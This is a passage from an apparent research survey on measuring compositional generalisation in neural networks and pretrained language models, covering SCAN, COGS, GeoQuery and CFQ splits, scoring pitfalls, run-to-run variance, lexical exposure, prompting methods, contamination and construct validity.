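The divergence depends on what the researcher counts as an atom and a compound, and Shaw and colleagues suggest trying other definitions. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies the method to the Europarl collection of translated texts. Its atoms are the dictionary forms of words and the grammatical relations between them, and each compound consists of two words and their relation. Other definitions would have given different splits and numbers. Any test of composition depends on someone deciding which parts count as familiar, but Keysers and colleagues' method at least requires the researcher to state that decision.

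Bogin and colleagues question whether divergence is the best predictor of difficulty. They propose that a query is hard if it contains a small fragment unlike any in training. They tested both measures against the average accuracy of four pretrained models on 124 splits of COVR and 50 splits of Overnight, two other datasets of questions and queries. Divergence had a correlation with accuracy of 0.36 on COVR and 0.60 on Overnight. Their rule had correlations of 0.62 to 0.79 on COVR and 0.83 to 0.91 on Overnight, depending on fragment size.

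A likely reason is that divergence summarises the whole test set, while exact match scores each query separately. One fragment that the model cannot produce makes the whole answer wrong, however familiar the rest of the query is. Bogin and colleagues' rule therefore scores each query by its least familiar fragment. It also treats a fragment as more familiar if similar ones appear in training, whereas divergence treats every absent compound as equally new.

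Divergence can be defended on the grounds that Keysers and colleagues designed it for building splits, while Bogin and colleagues tested it on splits made in other ways. Bogin and colleagues' rule also keeps the central idea that models fail on combinations absent from training. On COVR, when a model failed on a query with an unseen fragment, its first mistake came at such a fragment 76.5 per cent of the time. On the other datasets the figure was between 28 and 45 per cent, so much of the difficulty there must come from something else.

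The newest objection, a more fundamental one, comes from Moisio and colleagues' 2026 experiments with 120 versions of SCAN. Accuracy rose as compound divergence increased, the opposite of Keysers and colleagues' result. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for versions with more verbs, 0.96 for versions with more verb-and-direction patterns, and 0.89 for versions with more patterns of three phrases. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is.

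This can happen because of how the divergence is calculated. Suppose that training and test contain the same compounds in the same proportions, so that the divergence is zero. If commands with new verbs then make up nine tenths of the training set, each of the original compounds becomes ten times rarer there. The divergence rises to 0.21, although every compound in the test still occurs in training. The network also has many more verbs from which to learn how verbs behave. A high divergence can therefore mean that the test is further from the training data, or that the training data are more varied than the test, and these have opposite effects on accuracy.

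This objection can be partly answered, because Keysers and colleagues' claim concerns different splits of one dataset with the atom divergence held close to zero. Moisio and colleagues added new atoms to the training data, which also raised the atom divergence, and they acknowledge that the compound divergence in their experiments is of a specific kind. Their result does not contradict the CFQ experiment, where the set of available examples stayed the same, but it is evidence against using divergence to compare the difficulty of different datasets, or of one dataset before and after adding training examples.

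## Passing without composing, and failing for other reasons

Researchers often read a score on a compositional split as a measure of whether a model can compose. That reading depends on four premises:

1. The training data fix the rules that the test requires.
2. Only a learner that composes can pass the test.
3. A learner that composes will not fail for some other reason.
4. The result holds beyond this dataset.

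A high score is evidence of composition only if a model cannot pass in some other way. A low score is evidence against composition only if the training data determine the rules and nothing else causes the model to fail. The dispute over whether a learner could know that "jump" is a verb is about the training data, and comparisons between datasets concern how far a result generalises. The remaining questions are whether a model can pass without composing and whether a model that composes can still fail.

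### Producing SCAN's actions without remembering them

Bastings and colleagues argue that simple networks can do well on SCAN although they "do not use composition in any interesting way". They reason from SCAN's grammar, in which an answer consists of the actions for one phrase or for two phrases in a row, and neither phrase affects the other's actions. Repetition within a phrase only requires counting, up to the 24 actions of the longest phrase. For "jump twice after walk left", a network can go to "walk left", produce LTURN WALK, then move to "jump twice" and produce JUMP JUMP, all without tracking which actions it has already produced.

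They tested this by no longer feeding the decoder the action it had just produced. The decoder could still count because it kept its state.

They also made a dataset, NACS, for which this should matter. NACS is SCAN backwards, so the network reads the actions and writes a command. Several commands can yield the same actions, and the scoring accepts any of them. Four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and WALK JUMP could be "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". For WALK JUMP, the decoder must follow "walk" with "and jump" but "jump" with "after walk", so it needs to know what it has already written.

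The table gives average accuracy over three runs for a GRU with attention.

| Network and task | Random | Length | Turn-left | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network, SCAN | 100.0% | 18.1% | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Link to previous output cut, SCAN | 100.0% | 17.8% | 90.8% | 0.7% |
| Complete network, NACS | 99.8% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 0.0% |
| Link to previous output cut, NACS | 51.2% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

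On the random split, cutting the decoder's link to its previous output made no difference to the SCAN score but halved the score on NACS. On the turn-left split, the network without this link did far better than the full network on SCAN and far worse on NACS. Bastings and colleagues had predicted that a weaker decoder might do better on SCAN. A decoder that sees its previous output can learn which actions usually follow each other in training, which hurts its performance when the test requires unusual sequences. The same explanation fits T5's errors on GeoQuery's TMCD split, where it wrote familiar sequences of symbols in place of new ones.

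The weaker decoder does not always do better, though. Cutting the link lowered the GRU's score on the jump split, and it lowered an LSTM's score on turn-left from 83.8 to 57.6 per cent. On turn-left, the complete GRU and LSTM each had a standard deviation of 16.8 points, so three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. The experiment does show that a network can get full marks on SCAN's random split without access to its previous output.

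Bastings and colleagues recommend NACS partly because real tasks such as translation also require a model to keep track of what it has written. Their translation results support that claim only weakly. In English-to-French translation, the complete GRU scored 32.1 BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and the cut GRU scored 30.2.

Later NACS scores are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report that T5 scores 95.8 per cent on the NACS jump split and 95.0 per cent on SCAN's, and most of their other models also have similar scores on the two datasets. However, the NACS example they print maps a command to actions, as SCAN does, so it is unclear whether their models performed the reversed task.

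### Is phrase-by-phrase translation a form of composition?

One could reply to Bastings and colleagues that translating phrase by phrase is exactly what SCAN's rules require. Shaw and colleagues point out that grammars which pair phrases in one language with phrases in another capture the formal principle of compositionality, in which the structure of the output mirrors the structure of the input. Their rule-extracting program solved SCAN with 21 such pairings, and applying them seems to be a clear case of composition. On this view, the experiment with the cut link shows that SCAN is a poor substitute for translation because it does not test a model's memory for its own output. It does not show that a model can pass SCAN without composing.

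Whether the reply works depends on the size of the phrases. The phrase-book learner also translates phrase by phrase, but it memorises each phrase whole and cannot break it into parts. Its score on each split can serve as a baseline. In the turn-left split, it knows "turn left" but not "turn left twice" or "turn left thrice". It can join "turn left" to itself or to any of the 99 phrases without "turn left", in either order and with either conjunction, so it can translate 2 × (2 × 99 + 1) = 398 of the 1,208 test commands. The same calculation for the jump split gives 2 × (2 × 81 + 1) = 326 of 7,706.

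| SCAN split | Score of the phrase-book learner |
|---|---|
| Random | 100%, if every phrase occurs in training |
| Turn-left | 32.9% |
| Length | 19.8% |
| Jump | 4.2% |
| Around-right | 0% |

The GRU with the cut link scored 90.8 per cent on turn-left, so it must have correctly carried out "turn left twice" or "turn left thrice" in many commands, although it had never seen either phrase. This is composition inside a phrase, which supports the reply. A high score on SCAN's compositional splits does require a learner to build some phrases from their parts.

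A model can pass a compositional split without learning a general rule. Lake and Baroni's LSTM did well on the turn-left split but failed on commands simpler than ones it got right. A score only counts correct answers, and a model can produce many of them by relying on a collection of partial regularities. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) therefore looks for compositional structure in a network's internal representations instead of inferring it from the score. It reports that this structure predicts how well the network generalises, and that rewarding it during training improves generalisation.

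How much composition a test requires also depends on what it holds out of training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studied COGS, a dataset that pairs computer-generated English sentences with logical formulas. Sequence-to-sequence models could do well when the test put familiar words into known structures, but their accuracy was close to zero when it required new sentence structures. Parsers with compositional principles built in were nearly perfect on the new structures. It therefore looks much safer to assume that only a learner that composes can pass when the test requires new structures.

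### How training choices change the score

A network might also fail even though it could have learned the rules. Differences in training may partly explain why Bastings and colleagues' GRU needed far fewer added "jump" commands than Lake and Baroni's networks. Csordás and colleagues found that training choices can matter even more for Transformers.

Their clearest example is COGS, on which the dataset's creators had reported 35 per cent accuracy for a Transformer. Csordás and colleagues ran the original program without early stopping, which ends training once performance on a set of validation examples stops improving. This change alone raised accuracy to 65 per cent. The validation examples were of the same kind as the training examples, and the network soon got nearly all of them right, so early stopping had ended training while accuracy on new combinations was still rising.

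Bastings and colleagues, by contrast, had introduced early stopping because they thought a fixed amount of training might miss the best solution. They also used validation examples of the same kind as the training examples. Their networks and other settings differed from Lake and Baroni's too, so early stopping may not have caused their higher scores. In both cases, the validation examples contained none of the combinations the test required, so they were little help in deciding when to stop.

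Other settings had similarly large effects. A Transformer represents each word and each position as a list of numbers and adds the two lists together. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling these numbers on COGS. All three scored 100 per cent on the validation examples, but 62, 78 and 80 per cent on new combinations. With a few more changes, their best network reached 81 per cent. On PCFG, a dataset of instructions for rearranging lists, training for about nine times as long raised the score on longer instructions from 50 to 65 per cent.

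With other settings, Transformers largely have the ability that their original score of 35 per cent on COGS might have suggested they lack. But better settings do not remove every failure. On the MCD splits of CFQ, the dataset of questions about films, the best network that Csordás and colleagues trained averaged 20 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the original study.

### Choosing settings without learning about the test

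Keysers and colleagues advise against choosing the settings with validation examples that contain new combinations like those in the test, because this leaks information about the test. A researcher who keeps the settings that work best on such examples has tuned the network for one particular kind of new combination. The score then measures whether a type of network can be made to generalise in that way, not whether it would generalise to a test that nobody had prepared it for.

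Keysers and colleagues therefore chose their settings on a random split of CFQ and used them for all the other splits, including SCAN's. Shaw and colleagues likewise tuned T5 on random divisions of the training data. Other studies have been less strict. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) chose two settings using COGS's validation set of new combinations, then trained the final models from new starting weights. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used a tenth of the held-out SCAN commands to decide when to stop training. That study was designed to predict which commands a network will get wrong, so its conclusions depend less on exact accuracy.

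Csordás and colleagues' COGS scores have the same problem. They examined accuracy on the test of new combinations during training, and write that they had no other choice because COGS and most similar datasets had no separate validation set that they considered suitable. Their 81 per cent shows what a Transformer can do with good settings, but a researcher with only ordinary validation examples could not have identified those settings.

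Csordás and colleagues propose that datasets include both a validation set with new combinations and a harder test set. For a length split, the validation set could have medium-length answers and the test set the longest ones. A network tuned too closely to the validation set would then do badly on the test set. Researchers could also develop a method on one dataset and test it on another that poses the same kind of problem.

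### Right answers marked wrong, and wrong answers marked right

Exact match is fair on SCAN, but on GeoQuery it can reject a correct query. The FunQL function "intersection" returns whatever belongs to both of two sets, so the intersection of *a* and *b* is the same as the intersection of *b* and *a*. For the question about the state with the highest peak, these two queries are equivalent:

```
answer(intersection(state, loc_1(highest(place))))
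answer(intersection(loc_1(highest(place)), state))
```

Exact match accepts only the order used in the dataset, so a model that worked out the meaning correctly but put the sets in the other order would get no credit.

Shaw and colleagues measured the effect for a combined system that uses their rule-extracting program when it produces a query and T5 otherwise. On GeoQuery's standard split, comparing answers instead of queries raised the system's accuracy by 2.1 points, or about six of the 280 questions. The effect could be larger on a compositional split, where the model has less evidence of which order the dataset uses for a new combination.

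Comparing answers creates the opposite problem. Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, list GeoQuery among the datasets on which this method can accept wrong queries. For example, Alaska is the largest state and also has the highest peak in the United States. If a model were asked which state has the highest peak and wrote a query for the largest state, it would get full credit despite a serious error of composition. Deng and colleagues describe one improvement, which is to run the model's query and the correct one on several artificial databases designed so that queries with different meanings are likely to return different answers.

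Sun and colleagues found a much larger scoring error. T5 was often marked wrong for putting spaces in different places from the reference queries, although spacing does not affect their meaning. Ignoring spaces raised T5's score on GeoQuery's TMCD split by 40.7 points, to 54.1 per cent. On COGS, T5 went from zero to among the best models. T5 also has no "<" symbol in its vocabulary, so Sun and colleagues had to restore that symbol in its output before scoring. *ReCOGS* (2023) similarly traces failures on COGS to incidental details of its logical formulas.

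Some errors have nothing to do with new combinations. BART sometimes added or left out parentheses on GeoQuery's standard split as well as on its compositional ones. Neural-BTG, a model designed for compositional tasks, confused left and right on SCAN's random split and scored only 12.3 per cent there. It made the same mistake on a split that held out a SCAN template, so its score of 0.9 per cent on that split is very weak evidence of whether it can compose. A compositional score is difficult to interpret without the random-split score, which measures how often a model fails even without new combinations.

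### Variation between runs

Training begins with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with very different scores. Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the original COGS program from 1 to 2, and accuracy dropped to 2.5 per cent. The result also depended on the type of graphics processor. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) had already found that the seed could determine whether a network generalised on a simple symbol-replacement task.

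Sun and colleagues ran T5 and BART three times on SCAN's turn-left split. T5 averaged 70.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 points, and BART averaged 63.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 19. The runs varied too much to show which model is better. T5 was much more stable on GeoQuery's TMCD split, where its standard deviation was below half a point. Sun and colleagues also compared how two sets of runs on the same split ranked the models. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across all their datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

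An average can also conceal what individual runs learned. For example, the two-stream network of Russin and colleagues had a mean score on the jump split well below its median. An average of 50 per cent could mean that every run got half of the commands right, or that half of the runs learned the rule and the others learned nothing useful, and these would be very different findings about systematicity.

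Russin and colleagues suggest that the jump split itself causes some of this variation. "Jump" appears in training only in the simplest possible command, so small differences in how the network represents the word can have large effects in longer commands. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports a similar case. A Transformer trained with extra prediction tasks on SCAN's MCD splits, using five seeds, gave stable and almost perfect results on two of the three splits. On the other, the best run scored 100 per cent, but the average was only somewhat above 90. The training set for that split has no commands like "jump after walk twice", with an unrepeated phrase before "after" and a phrase containing "twice" following it. When the training data lack a pattern like this, the starting weights may determine how the network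 handles it.

### How precise a score on 440 questions can be

Even a model that gave the same answers in every run would have an uncertain score on GeoQuery, because the test sets are small. Consider T5-Base's 54.3 per cent on the 440 questions of the TMCD test. If the questions were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, the standard error would be the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

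√(0.543 × 0.457 / 440) = 0.02375

1.96 × 0.02375 = 0.047

The interval therefore extends about 4.7 points either way, from 49.6 to 59.0 per cent. The gap between this score and T5-Base's 92.9 per cent on the standard split is far too large for sampling error to explain.

T5-3B scored 51.6 per cent on the same test, with 12 fewer correct answers than the smaller T5-Base. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would be about 6.6 points either way, more than twice the difference itself. Because both models answered the same questions, a more precise comparison can use only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A difference of 12 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if there were fewer than about 38 such questions. Without knowing how many there were, we can't treat the scores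 as evidence that the larger model is worse at composition.

This kind of uncertainty hardly applies to SCAN's jump split, because its test set contains every longer command with "jump" that the grammar allows. Variation between runs matters more there. On GeoQuery, the interval also leaves out the effect of the choice of split. In Long and colleagues' study, that choice changed the scores by far more than sampling error within a single test would suggest.

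## What counts as unseen for a pretrained model

A compositional split controls which combinations appear in the training set, but not what appeared in a model's pretraining text. T5's pretraining text contains about a trillion tokens of English from the web (a token is a word or part of a word). T5 has therefore learned that "jump" is a verb before it trains on SCAN's jump split, whose training set leaves this open. Before it trains on GeoQuery, it has also learned that "river" is a noun and that rivers run through states.

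Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, describe two ways in which lexical exposure can undermine a split. Lexical exposure is a pretrained model's earlier contact with words that the benchmark treats as new. The model has almost certainly seen the held-out word in the contexts that the split withholds, and has seen it far more often than the split is meant to allow.

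### T5 finds "jump" easy and "turn left" hard

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned five sizes of the pretrained model T5 on SCAN, meaning they trained each one further on the benchmark's training set. They also trained the smallest size from random weights.

| Network | Jump | Turn-left | Around-right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
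| LSTM (Lake and Baroni; Loula and colleagues) | 0.1% | 90.0% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| T5-Small without pretraining | 1.4% | 45.7% | 5.3% | 19.4% |
| T5-Small | 84.1% | 73.0% | 31.8% | 10.9% |
| T5-Base | 99.5% | 62.0% | 33.2% | 14.4% |
| T5-Large | 98.3% | 69.2% | 46.8% | 5.2% |
| T5-3B | 99.0% | 65.1% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| T5-11B | 98.3% | 87.9% | 49.2% | 2.0% |

The LSTM from 2018 almost always failed on the jump split and usually succeeded on turn-left. T5-Base is nearly perfect on jump but fails on more than a third of the turn-left examples. This reversal strongly suggests that the two splits don't measure the same general ability.

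T5-Small has the same design with and without pretraining, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of pretraining most clearly. Pretraining raised accuracy by 83 points on the jump split but by only about 27 on turn-left and around-right, and it lowered accuracy on the length split. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly places similar words close together in the model's internal representations, so that the model can substitute one for another. In Lake and Baroni's LSTM, the representation of "jump" was far from those of the other verbs.

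Substitution helps less with "turn left", which is two words and, unlike "walk left", has no action after the turn. Knowing that "turn" is a verb like "walk" might even mislead the model.

T5's score on the jump split is still evidence of some composition, because the model has to apply "twice" and "around left" to a verb that it saw only by itself in SCAN's training set. But Patel and colleagues got nearly perfect scores from networks without pretraining by training them on more verbs. Pretraining supplies far more verbs than that, so T5 may succeed for the same reason.

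Having seen a word in pretraining is not enough for a model to generalise with it, though. Sun and colleagues found that BART, which is also pretrained, scored 99.1 per cent on SCAN's random split but 0.4 per cent on jump. The benefit of pretraining also doesn't seem to come entirely from English. Orhan (2021) reports in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* that pretraining only on other languages, or only on computer code, also made models generalise better on SCAN and on COGS, the dataset of computer-generated sentences and logical formulas. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse. Code contains many English words, including "left" and "run", so the code experiment does not entirely rule out that the models benefited from having seen the words before.

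### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

A person who understands "dax twice" on first hearing already knows English and how its verbs behave, so only "dax" is new. A pretrained model given an invented word is in much the same position, so an invented word matches Lake and Baroni's example more closely than "jump" does.

Kim and colleagues tried this on COGS. In its training set, "hedgehog" appears in a single sentence, as part of the subject, and the test uses it as part of the object. They replaced 21 such words with strings like "bahufowu", both in the sentences and in the formulas, and searched T5's pretraining text to confirm that the strings did not occur there. The change does not alter the structure of any example, so it should not affect a model that relies on structure alone. T5-Base's accuracy fell from 83 per cent to between 64 and 69 per cent, depending on the kind of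 string. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the model's generalisation by 14 to 19 points.

Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to SCAN's turn-left split and to two splits of GeoQuery. They used strings of random letters and strings of alternating consonants and vowels. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with a range where the two kinds of string gave different results.

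| Split | Words | T5 | BART | Transformer, no pretraining | LSTM, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN turn-left | original | 70.3 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 61.1 |
| SCAN turn-left | invented | 17.7–20.0 | 23.9–37.7 | 60.4–61.9 | 59.0–69.4 |
| GeoQuery standard | original | 92.5 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 74.0 |
| GeoQuery standard | invented | 88.8–89.4 | 79.9–84.2 | 80.5–82.7 | 76.7–77.1 |
| GeoQuery TMCD | original | 54.1 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 35.8 |
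| GeoQuery TMCD | invented | 43.1–43.3 | 40.8–41.4 | 37.5–37.6 | 35.5–35.9 |

The two networks without pretraining show no comparable drop, as expected, because "river" and "bahufowu" are equally meaningless to a network that starts from random weights. This result also shows that the invented words did not make the combinations harder.

The pretrained models lost much of their advantage. On the TMCD split, T5's lead over the Transformer shrank from 16 points to less than 6. On turn-left, T5 fell from the best of the four to the worst, scoring below the 32.9 per cent that the phrase-book learner would get without understanding "twice". Sun and colleagues also prepared versions of the jump split with invented words but give no scores for them, so their study does not show how much of its success on jump T5 would keep.

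### Are invented strings hard for other reasons?

The drop could come from pretrained models having trouble reproducing unfamiliar words rather than combining them. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has no single token for "bahufowu", so it splits the word into pieces, some only one letter long. T5 then has to treat the pieces as one word and reproduce them in the right order in its answer, and a mistake in doing so would be closer to a spelling error than to a failure of composition.

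Kim and colleagues' results only weakly support this explanation. If the number of pieces were the main problem, T5 should do worse with longer strings, but it scored 68 per cent with random strings of 15 or more letters and 64 per cent with shorter, pronounceable ones.

They also built a control test in which each invented word keeps the role it had in training. If "bahufowu" was part of a subject in training, it is also part of a subject in a new test sentence. The comparison below leaves out the part of the COGS test that requires new sentence structures.

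| What stands in for words like "hedgehog" | Word in its old role | Word in a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Invented strings | 69.9–78.3% | 74.0–79.8% |
| New single tokens, random starting values | 79.3% | 36.8% |

Invented strings lowered T5's scores at least as much when a word kept the role it had in training as when it took a new one. Most of the loss on COGS therefore seems to come from the difficulty of handling an unfamiliar word after a single example. T5's familiarity with words like "hedgehog" did raise the original scores, as Kim and colleagues argue, but the results don't show that having read sentences with a hedgehog as the object made a difference.

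The standard GeoQuery split can serve as a rough control. Invented words lower T5's score by three or four points on this split and by eleven on the TMCD split, so the strings themselves probably explain only part of the larger drop. The TMCD split also has fewer training examples, which gives T5 less training on the new words. Many of T5's errors on the TMCD split involve a FunQL symbol that occurs in only one training example, and pretraining on English may help the model infer what such a symbol does.

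For the experiment in the last row of the table, Kim and colleagues avoided splitting words into pieces by adding a new token to T5's vocabulary for each of the 21 words. Each new token started with a random embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. T5 handled the new tokens fairly well in old roles but failed on most sentences that put them in new roles. About 97 per cent of its answers contained at least one of the new tokens, so it was able to produce them. Over the whole COGS test, accuracy fell from 83 to 32 per cent, and to 6 per cent when the new embeddings started as an average of the existing ones.

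This looks like much stronger evidence against T5's ability to compose, but another of their results makes it hard to interpret. With new tokens, T5-Small scored 75 per cent without pretraining and 28 per cent after full pretraining. Without pretraining, every embedding starts out random, so the new ones are no different from the rest. In a pretrained model, the other weights have adapted to embeddings learned from a trillion tokens of text, and they may not work well with a random new one. The low score could therefore reflect this mismatch rather than an inability to compose. The invented strings are probably the fairer test, because they consist of pieces that T5 has already learned, just as "dax" consists of familiar sounds.

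### Larger models and further training

Larger pretrained models do not consistently do better on SCAN. Accuracy on the jump split improves with model size only up to T5-Base, and accuracy on the length split falls to 2 per cent for the largest model. On the turn-left and around-right splits, accuracy fluctuates as size increases. Furrer and colleagues ran the models larger than T5-Base only once on these splits, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

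Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) studied the question more systematically in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, using GeoQuery and three other datasets. They fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and two sizes of PaLM, another family of Google models. Accuracy on compositional splits generally stayed flat or fell as the models grew, except on CFQ, the dataset of questions about films.

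The errors on GeoQuery suggest a reason. Larger fine-tuned models were more likely to answer a compositional test question with a query copied exactly from the training set. When asked "what river flows through m0", the largest T5 used the FunQL function for places located in m0 instead of the one for rivers that pass through it. In training, "river" comes before the first function 51 times and before the second only four times. In 72 per cent of its errors on that TMCD split, the model replaced the correct sequence of three symbols with one more common in training. On the length split, larger fine-tuned T5 models also produced shorter queries.

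Size alone does not seem to be the cause. Qiu and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains only a small set of numbers placed in front of each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With this method, larger models improved more, sometimes did better than fully fine-tuned ones, and showed no similar growth in copying. Similarly, Patel and colleagues' Transformer kept its general way of handling verbs only when they froze most of its weights. Fine-tuning a large model on a small, repetitive dataset may teach it that dataset's patterns while overwriting some of what it learned in pretraining.

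The reinforcement learning that Fu and Liu added to ordinary fine-tuning in May 2026 brought smaller gains on splits that require new combinations of ordinary length than on the length splits:

| Model and training | SCAN turn-left | GeoQuery template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 70.7–71.5% | 52.1–52.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary training | 78.1% | 73.7% |
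| Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning | 78.8–79.1% | 75.3–77.9% |

A gain of two points on 280 GeoQuery questions is about six questions, so these results do not establish much of an improvement on the template split. Fu and Liu did find that, on GeoQuery and CFQ, the models' wrong answers after reinforcement learning contained three-symbol sequences that were rarer in the training set than those in wrong answers after ordinary training. The models had evidently become less likely to copy frequent patterns.

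On turn-left, both models still score below the 2018 LSTM, which had no pretraining and far fewer parameters. This is probably because turn-left scores depend heavily on details of SCAN and the training procedure, rather than because the LSTM was better at composition in general.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also attempt a benchmark through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. The researcher puts a few solved examples into the prompt, followed by the test question, and the model continues the text. The model may have seen a combination in its pretraining text or in the prompt's examples, and a split controls only the examples.

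Qiu and colleagues found that in-context learning improved with model size, unlike fine-tuning. But even the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models. Its GeoQuery results also depended on which examples were in the prompt. On the TMCD split, it scored 66.4 per cent when the examples were chosen for having similar wording to the test question, and 75.5 per cent when they were chosen for sharing fragments with the correct query.

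In *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the SQL version of GeoQuery's template split. They counted a query as correct if it fetched the right answer. Accuracy was 15.4 per cent when the prompt only described the database and 42.3 per cent when it also contained one training example. Over eight datasets, the model averaged 10.1 per cent with five examples from the training sets and 28.2 per cent with five from the test sets, even though the researchers had removed any example with the same query as the question. Some of the remaining examples had queries that differed from the correct one mainly in their tables, columns and values. A template split is a much weaker test if the prompt can contain queries this similar to the answer.

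The best-known prompting result on SCAN concerns the length split. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses two prompts. One has eight examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones, and the other has 14 commands translated step by step into actions. The model first lists the parts of a new command, then translates them one at a time, starting with the simplest, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", whose parts are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".

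Zhou and colleagues compared this method with two others that use the same 14 commands but no decomposition. Chain-of-thought prompting keeps the worked steps, and standard prompting gives only the answers.

| Prompting method, with three OpenAI models | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
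| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

Decomposition therefore accounted for nearly all the difference. But the prompts also supply much of what a learner is meant to work out in the length split. Zhou and colleagues intended the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. One of the eight decompositions breaks up "look around right thrice and walk", which needs 25 actions and so belongs to the length split's test set. This command contains "look around right thrice", one of the phrases that Newman and colleagues found missing from the split's training set. The prompt does not give the actions for the command, but it shows the model how to break up the missing phrase.

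The form of the answers also makes the task easier. The model writes "look twice" as "LOOK" * 2, in Python notation, and a script expands the result. The model never has to write out 24 actions or predict where the sequence ends, which were major difficulties for earlier networks. The notation alone was not enough, though, since standard and chain-of-thought prompting also used it and reached only about 16 per cent accuracy.

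The model's contribution was to apply the procedure reliably to thousands of commands, with only 13 errors. In six of them it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", in one case repeating a turn and a run nine times instead of twelve. In the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

The result is good evidence that a language model can carry out a compositional procedure after seeing a few demonstrations, but not that it would discover the procedure from the split's training commands. Noviello and colleagues' system, which applied SCAN's rules in small steps, likewise succeeded where a Transformer that only had the rules failed.

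### When the benchmark itself is in the pretraining data

Pretraining text may contain the benchmark itself as well as its words, which is called contamination. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that GeoQuery and similar datasets are on the code-sharing site GitHub and may also be in the datasets that developers use to train models to follow instructions. GeoQuery is so small that memorizing it would take up very little of a large model's capacity.

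SCAN's grammar is also public. Lake and Baroni printed every rule, and many later papers explain the jump split and give the correct answer to "jump twice". A model that learned the rules from these papers would still have to apply them, but a high score would no longer show that it can infer them from examples. Splitting the commands differently cannot solve this, because the rules would still be public.

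The older results give little sign that models had memorised the answers. Code-davinci-002 solved fewer than a fifth of the length split without decomposition. Fu and Liu's models did no better even after fine-tuning on SCAN, and GPT-3.5 solved 15.4 per cent of GeoQuery's template test when it saw no examples. This evidence is inconclusive because a model may have memorised answers in one format but fail to produce them in another, such as Python notation.

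A high score is harder to judge. On the three MCD splits of CFQ, Fu and Liu's Llama-3.1 averaged 81 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, while Furrer and colleagues' largest T5 had averaged 41 per cent. The rise could come from better pretraining, more code in the pretraining text, or contact with CFQ itself, which had been public for years when Llama-3.1 appeared. The scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. The same doubt would apply if a leading 2026 model scored nearly perfectly on SCAN.

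Invented words protect against memorised answers, but only partly against knowledge of the grammar, since a model might still recognise SCAN's structure. Researchers can also check which test combinations occur in the pretraining data. Peng, Uselis and colleagues do this in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. On artificial data, where they knew exactly what the model had seen, accuracy fell steadily as more of the combinations were new. For real benchmarks, they had to use a public collection of captioned images as a stand-in for the training data. Kim and colleagues could search T5's pretraining text because it is public. When a developer keeps that text private, outside researchers cannot establish which combinations are new to the model.

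## Do different splits rank models alike?

Researchers usually test models on SCAN because they expect the results to hold for new combinations beyond its jumping and turning commands. That expectation depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability researchers use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, where tests try to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality.

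Nobody can observe compositional ability directly either, so there are no true values to check a score against. Researchers can compare tests with each other, though. If two splits both measure the ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The scores should also agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both requirements to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and expresses them with a latent factor model. Applied to splits, a simple model of this kind divides a score into three parts:

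score = *λc* + *s* + *e*

A model's score on a split depends on its compositional ability, on everything else the split requires, such as understanding varied English, and on chance. Two splits that depend strongly on compositional ability will rank models similarly. If the other requirements have a larger effect, the rankings can differ even though both splits require composition.

### Systems that solve SCAN

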